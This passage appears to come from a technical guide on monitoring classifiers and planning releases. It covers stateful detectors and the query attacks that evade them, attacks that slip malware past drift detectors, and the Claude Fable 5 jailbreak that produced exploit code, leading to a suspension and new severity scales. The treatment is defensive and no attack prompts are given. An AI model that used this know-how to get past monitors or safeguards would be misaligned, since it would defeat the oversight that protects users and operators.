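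The person who reviews referred cases is another layer of defence, with their own miss rate. Suppose that of 1,000 fraudulent invoices, the company's classifier rejects 850, accepts 50 and refers 100 to the clerk, who recognises 70 as fraudulent. The company then pays the 50 that the classifier accepted and the 30 that the clerk missed, so the overall miss rate is 8%. It would be 5% if every referral were counted as a success and 15% if every referral were counted as a failure.

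Whether referrals to a human count as caught or missed can change which system looks best. In Yang's test, one judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Groups of three judges that included this one missed 5 actions each if referrals counted as caught, but 19 to 25 if they counted as missed. Changing the rule reversed five of the study's conclusions. Yang had no data on how well human reviewers would have done, so neither count measures the whole system. The invoice company can measure its clerk's miss rate by mixing known frauds into the clerk's ordinary work.

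Human reviewers also have limited time. If reviewers at the invented chat service spent three minutes on each of the 5,000 daily flags, the work would take 250 hours a day and require more than 30 full-time staff. Users would also have to wait for their answers. A chat service can instead send flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does when its biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5. An honest user then gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none, and an attacker gets help only from a less capable model.

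The failure map can guide referral without relying on the classifier's confidence. The invoice company could send the clerk every invoice in the rare language (condition B), even those the classifier labels genuine with high confidence. A fraudster could then no longer avoid the clerk by crafting an invoice in that language that gets such a label. The clerk would also receive all the honest invoices in that language, but there may be few enough to check them all. Dim photographs (condition A) are probably too common for that, so the company might refer only those of invoices above a certain amount, or ask the supplier for a better picture.

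## Monitoring a classifier after release

A failure map covers the attacks that testers tried before release. Attackers then try others, and ordinary inputs change too, so the map slowly goes out of date. A monitoring plan takes each row of the map and states which signal to log, the level at which it raises an alarm, who reviews the alarm and what that person may do. For the invented invoice company, the plan might look like this:

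| Condition | Signal to log | Alarm | Reviewer | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: poor photographs | Dim or blurred photographs per week (usually 160) | More than 195 | Clerk | Ask for better pictures; hold payments for two days |
| B: rare language | Invoices in that language per week (usually 10) | More than 20 | Clerk | Hold payments until suppliers confirm by telephone |
| C: guided resubmission | Rejected uploads that name the same bank account | The fifth | Fraud investigator | Stop automatic replies; block payments to that account |
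| Not on the map | Frauds found in random checks of accepted invoices | Any | Fraud investigator | Add a row to the map and start a repair |

If photographs arrived independently, chance would push the weekly count for A above 195 about once in six years. Real uploads vary more, for example at the end of a quarter, so the company should check this alarm level against last year's counts. Most alarms will still be false because attacks are rare, so the company's first response should be easy to undo.

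### Many similar queries

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the replies can still learn to evade a classifier. In *'Security Theater'*, Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018) simulated attackers who saw only whether a classifier accepted or rejected each input. Across ten datasets, these attackers evaded the classifiers more than 95% of the time on average. Such attacks usually change one input gradually, so the queries resemble each other.

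Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector for image classifiers that looks for this resemblance:

1. A neural network E turns each query into a list of 256 numbers, so that slightly altered copies of an image get similar lists.
2. For each new query x, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from x, which gives d(x) = (1/50) × Σ‖E(x) − E(xᵢ)‖.
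3. If d(x) is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears the account's history, and the service can close the account.

The detector's threshold was set to flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but one needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both rates are one detection per 51 queries, which is about the fastest possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries. An attacker therefore needs hundreds or thousands of accounts, which is a strong deterrent only if accounts are expensive. The defence has no effect on transfer attacks, because the attacker does all the searching on another model.

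Harmless queries can also resemble each other, such as successive pictures from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, added a second stage to deal with this. The first stage collects groups of at least 15 similar queries. The second takes the classifier's scores for each group in order of arrival and checks whether each score depends on earlier ones, as it would if the attacker were learning from the replies. It uses the Ljung–Box statistic,

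Q = n(n + 2) × [r₁²/(n − 1) + r₂²/(n − 2) + …],

where n is the number of queries and rₖ is the correlation between scores that are k queries apart. A large Q indicates a pattern that chance would seldom produce.

Lee and colleagues mixed the first 50 queries of various attacks with 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of them camera pictures. They compared their detector with Blacklight, which uses similarity alone. The table gives averages over five attacks.

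| Images | Detector | Attack queries caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, standard settings | 97% | 31% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two stages | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| ImageNet | Blacklight, tuned | 54% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Two stages | 100% | 6% |

The two-stage detector recognised attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Its 6% false positive rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines the rate both as a share of harmless queries and as a share of flagged ones. If it is a share of harmless queries, a service with a million queries a day would get about 60,000 false alarms a day.

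Tuning Blacklight removed its false alarms but also many of its detections. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of similarity detectors can catch at a given false positive rate. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested four such detectors and found at least one adaptive attack that succeeded at least 99% of the time on every combination of detector and dataset. It also found that 2 to 21 accounts were enough to defeat Chen and colleagues' detector. Lee and colleagues report that their first stage resisted Feng and colleagues' attack method, but that method predates their second stage and doesn't target it.

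### A limit on resubmissions

Condition C needs a faster check than a search for 50 similar queries, because 10% of fraudulent invoices in the invented records for the company got through within the first 50 tries. The company can count rejected uploads by the bank account they name, so that opening another website account doesn't reset the count. A fraudster can't change the bank account as freely as the invoice's wording.

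A fraudster limited to 50 tries per bank account could get back to 200 by using four accounts. If everything they learned with one account carried over to the next, their success rate would rise from 10% back to 90%, increasing their expected gain by 0.8 × $20,000 = $16,000. The three extra accounts would then be worth buying at up to about $5,300 each. A limit of five tries would be a much better deterrent, because the fraudster would need 39 extra accounts, which would be worth buying only at less than about $410 to $460 each.

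Honest suppliers will sometimes reach five rejections too, for example because of a faulty scanner, so the company shouldn't refuse a supplier outright at that point. It can stop sending automatic replies, which also deprives a fraudster of feedback, and have the investigator call the supplier on a number already on file. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for language models. Monitoring fails if attackers can retry freely under identities that the service can't link, so it requires either reliable links between identities or a cost for each new one.

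### Changes in the inputs

Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, or in how inputs relate to their correct classes. According to *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026), drift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and abrupt drift is the easiest to detect.

A simple drift detector compares each day's inputs with a fixed reference set. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for one feature at a time, such as the amount on an invoice. For every possible value, it computes the share of inputs in each set at or below that value. The test statistic, D, is the largest difference between the two shares. With a large reference set and n new inputs, the usual threshold for flagging drift is D > 1.36/√n. If the inputs have not drifted, D should exceed this threshold at most 5% of the time.

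Another common statistic, the population stability index (PSI), sorts the values into bins:

PSI = Σ (bᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(bᵢ/rᵢ),

where bᵢ and rᵢ are the shares of new and reference inputs in bin i. Companies often set the alarm at 0.2.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five detectors on census data for 30 simulated days without any drift. One of them, the population stability index (PSI), raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on an average of 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300. This is probably because, with ten bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9/n for n records. For 50 records that is 0.18, almost the alarm level, and with 14 features at least one will usually exceed that level.

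The KS test averaged fewer than 0.5 false alarms in 30 days and detected the largest drift, a 20-year shift in people's ages, on up to 90% of days. A third method, which compares whole records, had few false alarms but detected almost no drift. The KS result may be too favourable, because a 5% threshold should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days even for a single feature, and Singh drew the daily records from the reference data. A company should calibrate the alarm on its own data from weeks with no known drift.

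Detectors that track the classifier's errors, where labels are available, have a similar trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to set several of them to raise no false alarms on stable data, which was impossible for two of them. Of the others, one missed 60% of the changes in a standard test and another missed all of them. The detectors that could be calibrated also raised alarms when the inputs had changed but the correct way to classify them had not, so retraining was the wrong response. The paper's own monitor made no errors on the benchmark, which consisted of a few artificial data streams.

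A small attack hardly changes the overall distribution. A new attack that makes up a share π of the inputs can move the KS statistic by at most π. For 500 invoices, the threshold is 0.061, so an attack that makes up 1% of them is far too small to exceed it. The company would need at least 18,500 invoices for a shift of that size to reach the threshold. It can detect small attacks more easily by testing each row of the map separately, since ten attacks are 1% of 1,000 invoices but half of 20 invoices in a rare language.

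When a classifier updates itself, a monitor that waits for errors to accumulate can also miss drift. In experiments described in *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), small routine updates removed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors. The missed alarm may do little harm if the updates use legitimate data, but if attackers have supplied some of the data, the company gets no warning that its classifier is learning from it.

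### Attacks on a drift detector

Some companies use drift detectors to decide which inputs a person should inspect. An attacker then has to fool the classifier without triggering the drift detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, August 2026) tests how hard this is.

One set of experiments used two collections of harmful and harmless software, one for Windows and one for Android. In each, a neural network classified a month of new files, 6,212 for Windows and 4,103 for Android. A drift detector ranked the files by how unusual they were, and an analyst inspected the top 500. *SEED* (2026) gives about 80 files a day as a typical analyst's pace, so this would take more than six working days. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labelled the malware harmless and the malware stayed out of the top 500.

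The simulated attacker knew 10% of the training data and trained substitute models on it. They then searched for a single change that would work on all malware, and could only add to a file's features, because removing something might break the program. In the Windows collection, only 17 of 2,381 features could safely change. The results against the classifier alone, using a substitute of the same type, were:

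| Files | Permitted change | Success against the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 0.25 on a scale where 1 is a feature's full range | 77.7% |
| Windows | 0.5 | 97.6% |
| Windows | 1 | 100% |
| Android | 50 features | 72.1% |
| Android | 500 features | 98.9% |

Larger changes to malware generally fooled the classifier more often. But when Yang and colleagues added a drift detector called CADE, making an already large change larger could reduce the attacker's overall success. CADE measures how far a file is from the average harmless file and the average malicious file in a compressed representation. The largest changes moved malware well past the classifier's boundary but also made it unlike anything in the training data, so CADE could flag it.

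The other detector, Transcendent, measures distance from a decision boundary, so malware far on the harmless side can look typical of harmless software. Attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used the internal representation of a classifier like the one under attack than when it used CADE's kind of representation. A drift detector built on the classifier's own representation therefore adds less protection. When attackers tampered with the training data, adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful.

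The results come from changing lists of features, and an attacker would still have to produce working files with those features. For Android, Yang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could add any of 16,978 features without breaking the program, which favours the attacker.

### Why detecting attacks is hard

A detector that labels individual inputs as "attack" or "ordinary" is also a classifier, so an attacker can look for inputs that fool both models. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) describes attacks that bypassed all ten such detectors it examined. Many failed even against attackers who didn't know a detector was present.

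Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a theoretical reason. Suppose that a detector D classifies an ordinary input x correctly, and that for every altered version within distance ε it either gives the right class or raises an alarm. From D we can build a classifier, with no option to raise an alarm, that withstands every change of up to ε/2:

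1. Run D on the altered input x̂. If D gives a class, return it.
2. If D raises an alarm, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one on which it doesn't, and return the class that D gives there.

There is always a point for the search to find, because x is within ε/2 of x̂. Any point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. Within that distance, D raises an alarm whenever it is wrong, so the class is correct.

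A claim that a detector is robust to changes of a given size implies that a classifier can be robust to changes half as large. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 per colour value on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier can reach 90% against changes of 4/255, when the best known classifier reached about 79%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

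The theorem doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible, since the search in step 2 could take an impractical amount of computing. Tramèr argues that the classifiers the theorem implies are still implausible, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing does. The theorem applies only to detectors that judge one input at a time, so it doesn't cover the resubmission limit, which uses the history of a bank account, information the invoice doesn't contain. This is a good reason to prefer monitors that use information from outside the input.

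### Misses that no alarm caught

A false alarm usually comes to light when someone reviews it or complains, but a miss may go unnoticed. Experts label suspected malware by taking it apart or running it in an isolated environment, and *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) notes that neither method scales. The correct labels therefore often arrive late, as *ADAPT* (2025) points out. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools, so the finished program may be one that those tools are known to miss. The invoice company may learn of a fraud weeks later, when the real supplier asks for its money, but no such request will come if the supplier never existed.

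Random audits can estimate how many violations a classifier misses. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) describe how this works for social media in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. Reviewers check a random sample of items to estimate the total number of violations, then compare that total with the number the platform acted on to estimate the share it caught. The paper recommends grouping items by a classifier's score and sampling each group separately, because violations are too rare for a simple random sample to find many.

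Suppose that the invoice company accepted 98,000 invoices last year, caught 430 frauds, and now has auditors check 2,000 of the accepted invoices with the suppliers:

| Accepted invoices | Total | Checked | Frauds found | Invoices each check represents | Estimated missed frauds | 95% interval or upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor photographs | 8,000 | 1,000 | 12 | 8 | 96 | 50–167 |
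| All others | 90,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 90 | 0 | up to 270 |

The estimate of 96 missed frauds is close to the 100 that the failure map predicted for condition A. The estimated overall miss rate is 96/(96 + 430) = 18%. But the second group could contain as many as 270 missed frauds even though the auditors found none, which would raise the miss rate to 366/796 = 46%. The next audit should therefore take most of its sample from the second group. A simple random sample of 2,000 would probably have contained two or three frauds, too few to show that poor photographs were the main problem.

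Auditors make errors too, and when fraud is rare their false positives matter more than their misses. If they wrongly called one honest invoice in 1,000 fraudulent, they would find about one false fraud in each group. Those two errors would add 8 + 90 = 98 to the estimate and double it. If θ is the true share of frauds, r the share of frauds that auditors recognise and f their false positive rate, then

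measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ),  so  θ = (measured share − f)/(r − f).

The correction works only if r and f are known fairly precisely, so it is better to have a second person check every apparent fraud.

Pinterest runs such audits daily. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Items with more views or higher risk scores from the company's safety models are more likely to be selected. A language model labels the selected items, and the system weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection, as in the table above. People check a random subsample of the labels.

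Samples drawn using the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average, and larger changes trigger an alert to the person on call. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimates less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the confidence intervals 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself. Violations that the safety models miss tend to have low scores, so the sample contains few of them and each has a large weight in the estimate. Pinterest doesn't publish the absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how much harmful content gets through.

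Complaints also provide evidence of a classifier's errors. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) combines audits with records of appeals to calculate bounds on a platform's error rate. But appeals mostly reveal wrongful blocks, because a fraudster whose invoice was paid has no reason to complain.

### From a report to a repair

An alarm, an audit or an outside report should start the same process:

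1. Record the input, the version of the classifier, its score and the reply that the sender received.
2. Reproduce the failure, find out which component caused it, and estimate the harm. If the failure needs an urgent response, block the known attack with a temporary rule.
3. Collect or generate similar attacks and harmless look-alikes, and keep some of both out of training.
4. Retrain, then run regression tests, which compare the old and new versions on every row of the failure map, all earlier repairs and ordinary traffic.
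5. Release the new version to a small share of traffic first, and keep the old version ready.

Developers can retrain from scratch on all the data or continue training the existing model on the new examples. Continued training needs less computation, but the model may forget what it learned earlier. *SEED* warns that this is a practical danger for malware detectors because old families reappear. Attacks that seem obsolete should therefore stay in the regression tests.

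There is reasonable evidence that repairs are often narrow, including Rahman and Tajdari's results for left-out disguises and Zimmerli and colleagues' results for new colours. A small test can also hide a weak repair, because a classifier that stops all 30 known examples of an attack could still have a miss rate of about 10%.

Evidence on how quickly companies fix jailbreaks is much weaker. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but give no measurements. They disagree with Google's statement that such fixes need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Individual cases, such as Anthropic's repair of Claude Fable 5's classifier in June 2026, can't establish how long a typical repair takes.

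### Reporting flaws from outside

The process can't start if the person who finds a flaw has nowhere to report it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. To report those involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, researchers had to join either company's bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreements barred researchers from publishing flaws even after the company had fixed them, and left it unclear whether researchers could warn other companies with the same weakness.

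Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful answers confidential but letting researchers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a fixed period. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. Under the proposal, developers would accept reports year-round and publish their criteria for judging severity.

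In the longer term, both authors want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them consistently, notify every affected company and publish how long repairs take. They base this idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. They both work on finding such flaws and would benefit from these changes, but published repair times would also provide the evidence that is now missing.

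Parts of a system for reporting flaws after release already exist. After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its hacking abilities, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and researchers may publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. Anthropic and several partners also published a common scale for rating the severity of such jailbreaks. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. Developers don't have to respond to those reports, so the tool's usefulness depends on whether they choose to take part.

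## From test results to a release plan

Few developers fix every failure listed in a failure map before the planned release date. They have at least seven options for the remaining conditions and can choose a different one for each.

| Option | Suits | Does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Severe or irreversible harm that the release would make possible | Harm that the version now in use already causes |
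| Shadow deployment | Doubts about false positives on ordinary traffic | Attackers who adapt to the classifier's replies |
| Release to vetted users | Requests that are harmless from some people and dangerous from others | Stolen accounts |
| Narrower use | Failures on a type of input that the system can recognise | Failures on every type of input |
| Wider safety margin | Attacks that unlock only a little more than usual | Universal jailbreaks |
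| Fallback to a weaker model | Harm that requires the stronger model's abilities | Harm that the weaker model can also do |
| Release with a tested way to withdraw | Harm that starts small, comes to light quickly and is reversible | Anything an attacker can keep, such as a copy of the model |

How much harm a delay does depends on what stays in use meanwhile. Suppose the invented invoice company has a new classifier that halves its $100,000 annual loss from poor photographs (condition A) but is no better on invoices in the rare language (condition B). Each month of delay costs about $4,200 in frauds that the new classifier would have caught, and releasing it would not make results in the rare language any worse. Delay makes more sense when the release creates the danger, as with a language model that has a harmful ability no earlier model had.

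In a shadow deployment, the company runs the new classifier on live invoices but acts only on the old one's decisions. After four weeks and about 8,000 invoices, staff can check just the invoices on which the two disagree. This lets them learn, with little work, how many more honest suppliers the new classifier would reject. They learn much less about attacks, because fraudsters see only the old classifier's decisions and can't probe the new one. Checking only disagreements also leaves out frauds that both classifiers miss.

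Vetting helps when it is impossible to tell from the text of a request whether it is harmful. In its July post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic gives the example of penetration testing, in which security staff look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. A criminal would ask the model the same questions, so Anthropic expects to block such requests to Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

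For a company that plans to withdraw a faulty version, the speed of withdrawal may matter less than the speed of noticing. In the survey behind the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), AI companies had to state whether they could return to an earlier version of a model worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they had tested this in the past year. A separate item concerned restricting a single capability, such as web browsing, which does less damage to honest users. The loss before withdrawal is roughly

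loss per day × (days to notice + days to decide + days to withdraw).

Condition A costs the invoice company about $274 a day, or $137 over a 12-hour rollback. If the first complaint from a real supplier takes 30 days to arrive, the company loses another $8,200.

### Writing the criterion down

Large AI developers already publish rules for release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes the structure these rules share in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A developer identifies the main risks, sets a level of capability at which each becomes serious, tests whether a model has reached it, and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

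METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* as a template for developers whose models are well behind the most capable ones. Under the framework, such a model is safe to deploy, at least with respect to catastrophic risks, if its general capability is below a stated threshold, it scores substantially lower than human experts and earlier leading models on tests of dangerous abilities, and its developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data. Anyone with the scores and training records can check whether a model qualifies.

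OpenAI's rule requires more judgement. Under the 2025 revision, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. "Sufficiently" has no number attached, so the decision depends a lot on who makes it. A group of senior staff reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

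A smaller company can include both the numbers and the names in its criterion. The invoice company's criterion might read as follows (all details are invented).

The new classifier may approve invoices without a clerk if all of these hold, on data that nobody used in training:

1. In poor photographs from at least ten kinds of phone, it misses at most 47 of 400 frauds.
2. With the limit of five rejections in force, a red team that knows the design gets at most 2 of 100 frauds through in two weeks.
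3. In no reserved attack family does it miss more than the old classifier.
4. It rejects at most 1% of genuine invoices overall and at most 3% in any row of the map.
5. Staff have restored the old classifier within an hour, in a drill held in the past three months.

Whatever the results, a clerk checks every invoice in the rare language until the company has 300 test frauds in that language. The head of payments signs the release, and the fraud investigator can veto it.

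The first condition allows for chance by setting the limit at 47 misses in 400 poor photographs, the highest count that would let the company be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 15%. A classifier with a true miss rate of 10% would pass about 89% of the time, and one with a rate of 14% only about 11%. A developer who finds the limit too strict can collect more test photographs, which reduces the uncertainty without relaxing the standard.

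The criterion should also limit the number of attempts. A classifier that really misses 15% has about a 4% chance of passing a single test. If the developers make trivial changes and retest on fresh photographs until it passes, the chance of passing within ten attempts is nearly a third. The company should also write the criterion before anyone has seen the results, so that nobody can choose a threshold to suit them.

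### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 combined several of the options in the table. On 9 June 2026, the company released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. It released Fable 5 to the public behind safety classifiers with a much wider margin than at any earlier launch. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the release by moving staff from other teams.

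Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June, three days after the release, it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

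If a company can only switch a model off for all its users, it cannot comply with a restriction on some of them without cutting off the rest. Drills should therefore include withdrawing a model from one country, one group of customers or one kind of task.

Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead and the user receives a notice. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

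The government relaxed the controls in two steps, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 back for selected organisations, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the negotiations had brought "significant progress". On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, or whether they included variations that the new classifier had not seen in training. Even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who can keep trying will probably get through eventually. This may not matter much if the answers that get through are harmless, but only Anthropic and the government have published a view on whether they are.

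Anthropic argues that the original bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this account, the technique entered the safety margin but did not unlock anything that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous.

Most of the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The company reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick confirms that the government worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gives no test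 results. The best independent evidence came four weeks after Fable 5 returned, when FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak for the model. Amazon's technique was narrow, so that result can't show whether the government was right to worry about the technique.

One way to read the dispute favours the government. Its order of 12 June amounts to a demand for guardrails that nobody can circumvent, and there is a case for that demand. By Anthropic's own description, the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. If its abilities are dangerous enough to keep from the public, and one prompt can unlock some of them within three days, the guardrails have not provided the protection that justified the release. The government also had to act before anyone had established how much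 the technique unlocked.

Anthropic replies that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and that it acknowledged this at launch. Outside researchers largely agree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that universal jailbreaks affect even the most advanced models. The most recent one they mention got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's automated search had found no universal jailbreak for that model or for one other. Kumari reports in *Explained* (2026) that Microsoft advises developers to assume that attackers can manipulate a model and to limit what the model can reach. If these researchers are right, banning every model with a known bypass would mean banning all models.

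The government approved a classifier that, by the company's own figure, still let some attempts through. In June there was no agreed way to decide how serious a bypass must be before a government or company withdraws a model. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the uncertainty about future jailbreaks remained after the models returned.

### From an attack result to a severity rating

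Anthropic published a draft scale in July, which it had developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In November, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a similar framework. The accounts by Kumari and by Tom's Hardware, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), show how closely its axes follow Anthropic's:

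| Question | Anthropic's draft, July | Forum's version 1.0, November |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Capability gain. 0: no further. 4: expert-level results, or much faster work by experts, with severe consequences | Capability gain. 0: no further. 3: about as far as the model without safeguards |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | Breadth. 0: a single vulnerability | Capability scope. 0: one action or target. 3: at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
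| How much work turns it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation. Low: skilled prompting and many retries. High: one or two tries | Ease of deployment. 0: an expert has to steer it. 3: a novice can run an automated attack |
| How easily can an attacker obtain it? | Discoverability. 0: months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret. Highest: already public | Ease of discovery. 0: great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure. 3: anyone can look it up |

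Under the July draft, if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds up the four scores to find the provisional level. Assessors may raise this level, for example if the developer has no quick remedy or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious then, assuming no other tool could do so. Today every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same answer gives an attacker nothing new and scores CJS-0.

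If Anthropic's comparisons are right, weaker models could do everything in the report, so Amazon's finding would probably get the same rating. With a shared scale, the government might have responded more mildly in June, but only if it had trusted those comparisons or had time to repeat them. The rating depends heavily on which other models the assessor tests and how thoroughly. This is one reason to have someone other than the developer assign it, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose with their clearinghouse.

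Another drawback of measuring against existing tools is that a jailbreak's rating can fall even as attackers in general become more dangerous. Suppose one company releases a capable model whose safeguards an attacker can break for $58, the price FAR.AI estimated for Grok 4.5. A jailbreak that unlocks the same abilities in a better-defended model then adds little to what attackers can already do, so its rating falls. The rating helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of whether the world is getting safer.

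In the November version, all four axes now run from 0 to 3, and the Forum groups the first two under severity and the last two under likelihood. Capability gain now sets a ceiling on the final rating as well as a floor. In the July version, a jailbreak with a small gain could still collect points for being broad, easy to use and public. The ceiling limits how far those points can raise its rating. This seems sensible for ranking individual findings, though it gives even more weight to the axis that depends most on the choice of comparison. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero may still need attention under a company's ordinary policies. It is accepting comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

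Both versions cover only cyberattacks, and they rate the technique rather than what someone has done with it. According to Kumari, Microsoft prefers to judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data. A developer needs both kinds of judgement, because it can rate a technique before any harm occurs and later use the consequences to check whether the rating was right.

A rating becomes useful when the release plan assigns an action to each level in advance. A company might leave CJS-1 findings for the next retraining, widen the safety margin within a day for CJS-2, restrict the affected capability within hours for CJS-3, and withdraw the model for CJS-4. Anthropic has committed to start deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately when it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also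 setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

The Fable 5 plan had one main decision point, the public release. OpenAI describes a sequence of them in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, gives a detailed account of its stages:

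| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work | The model's own training, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations use it | The model's own training, classifiers and later investigation |

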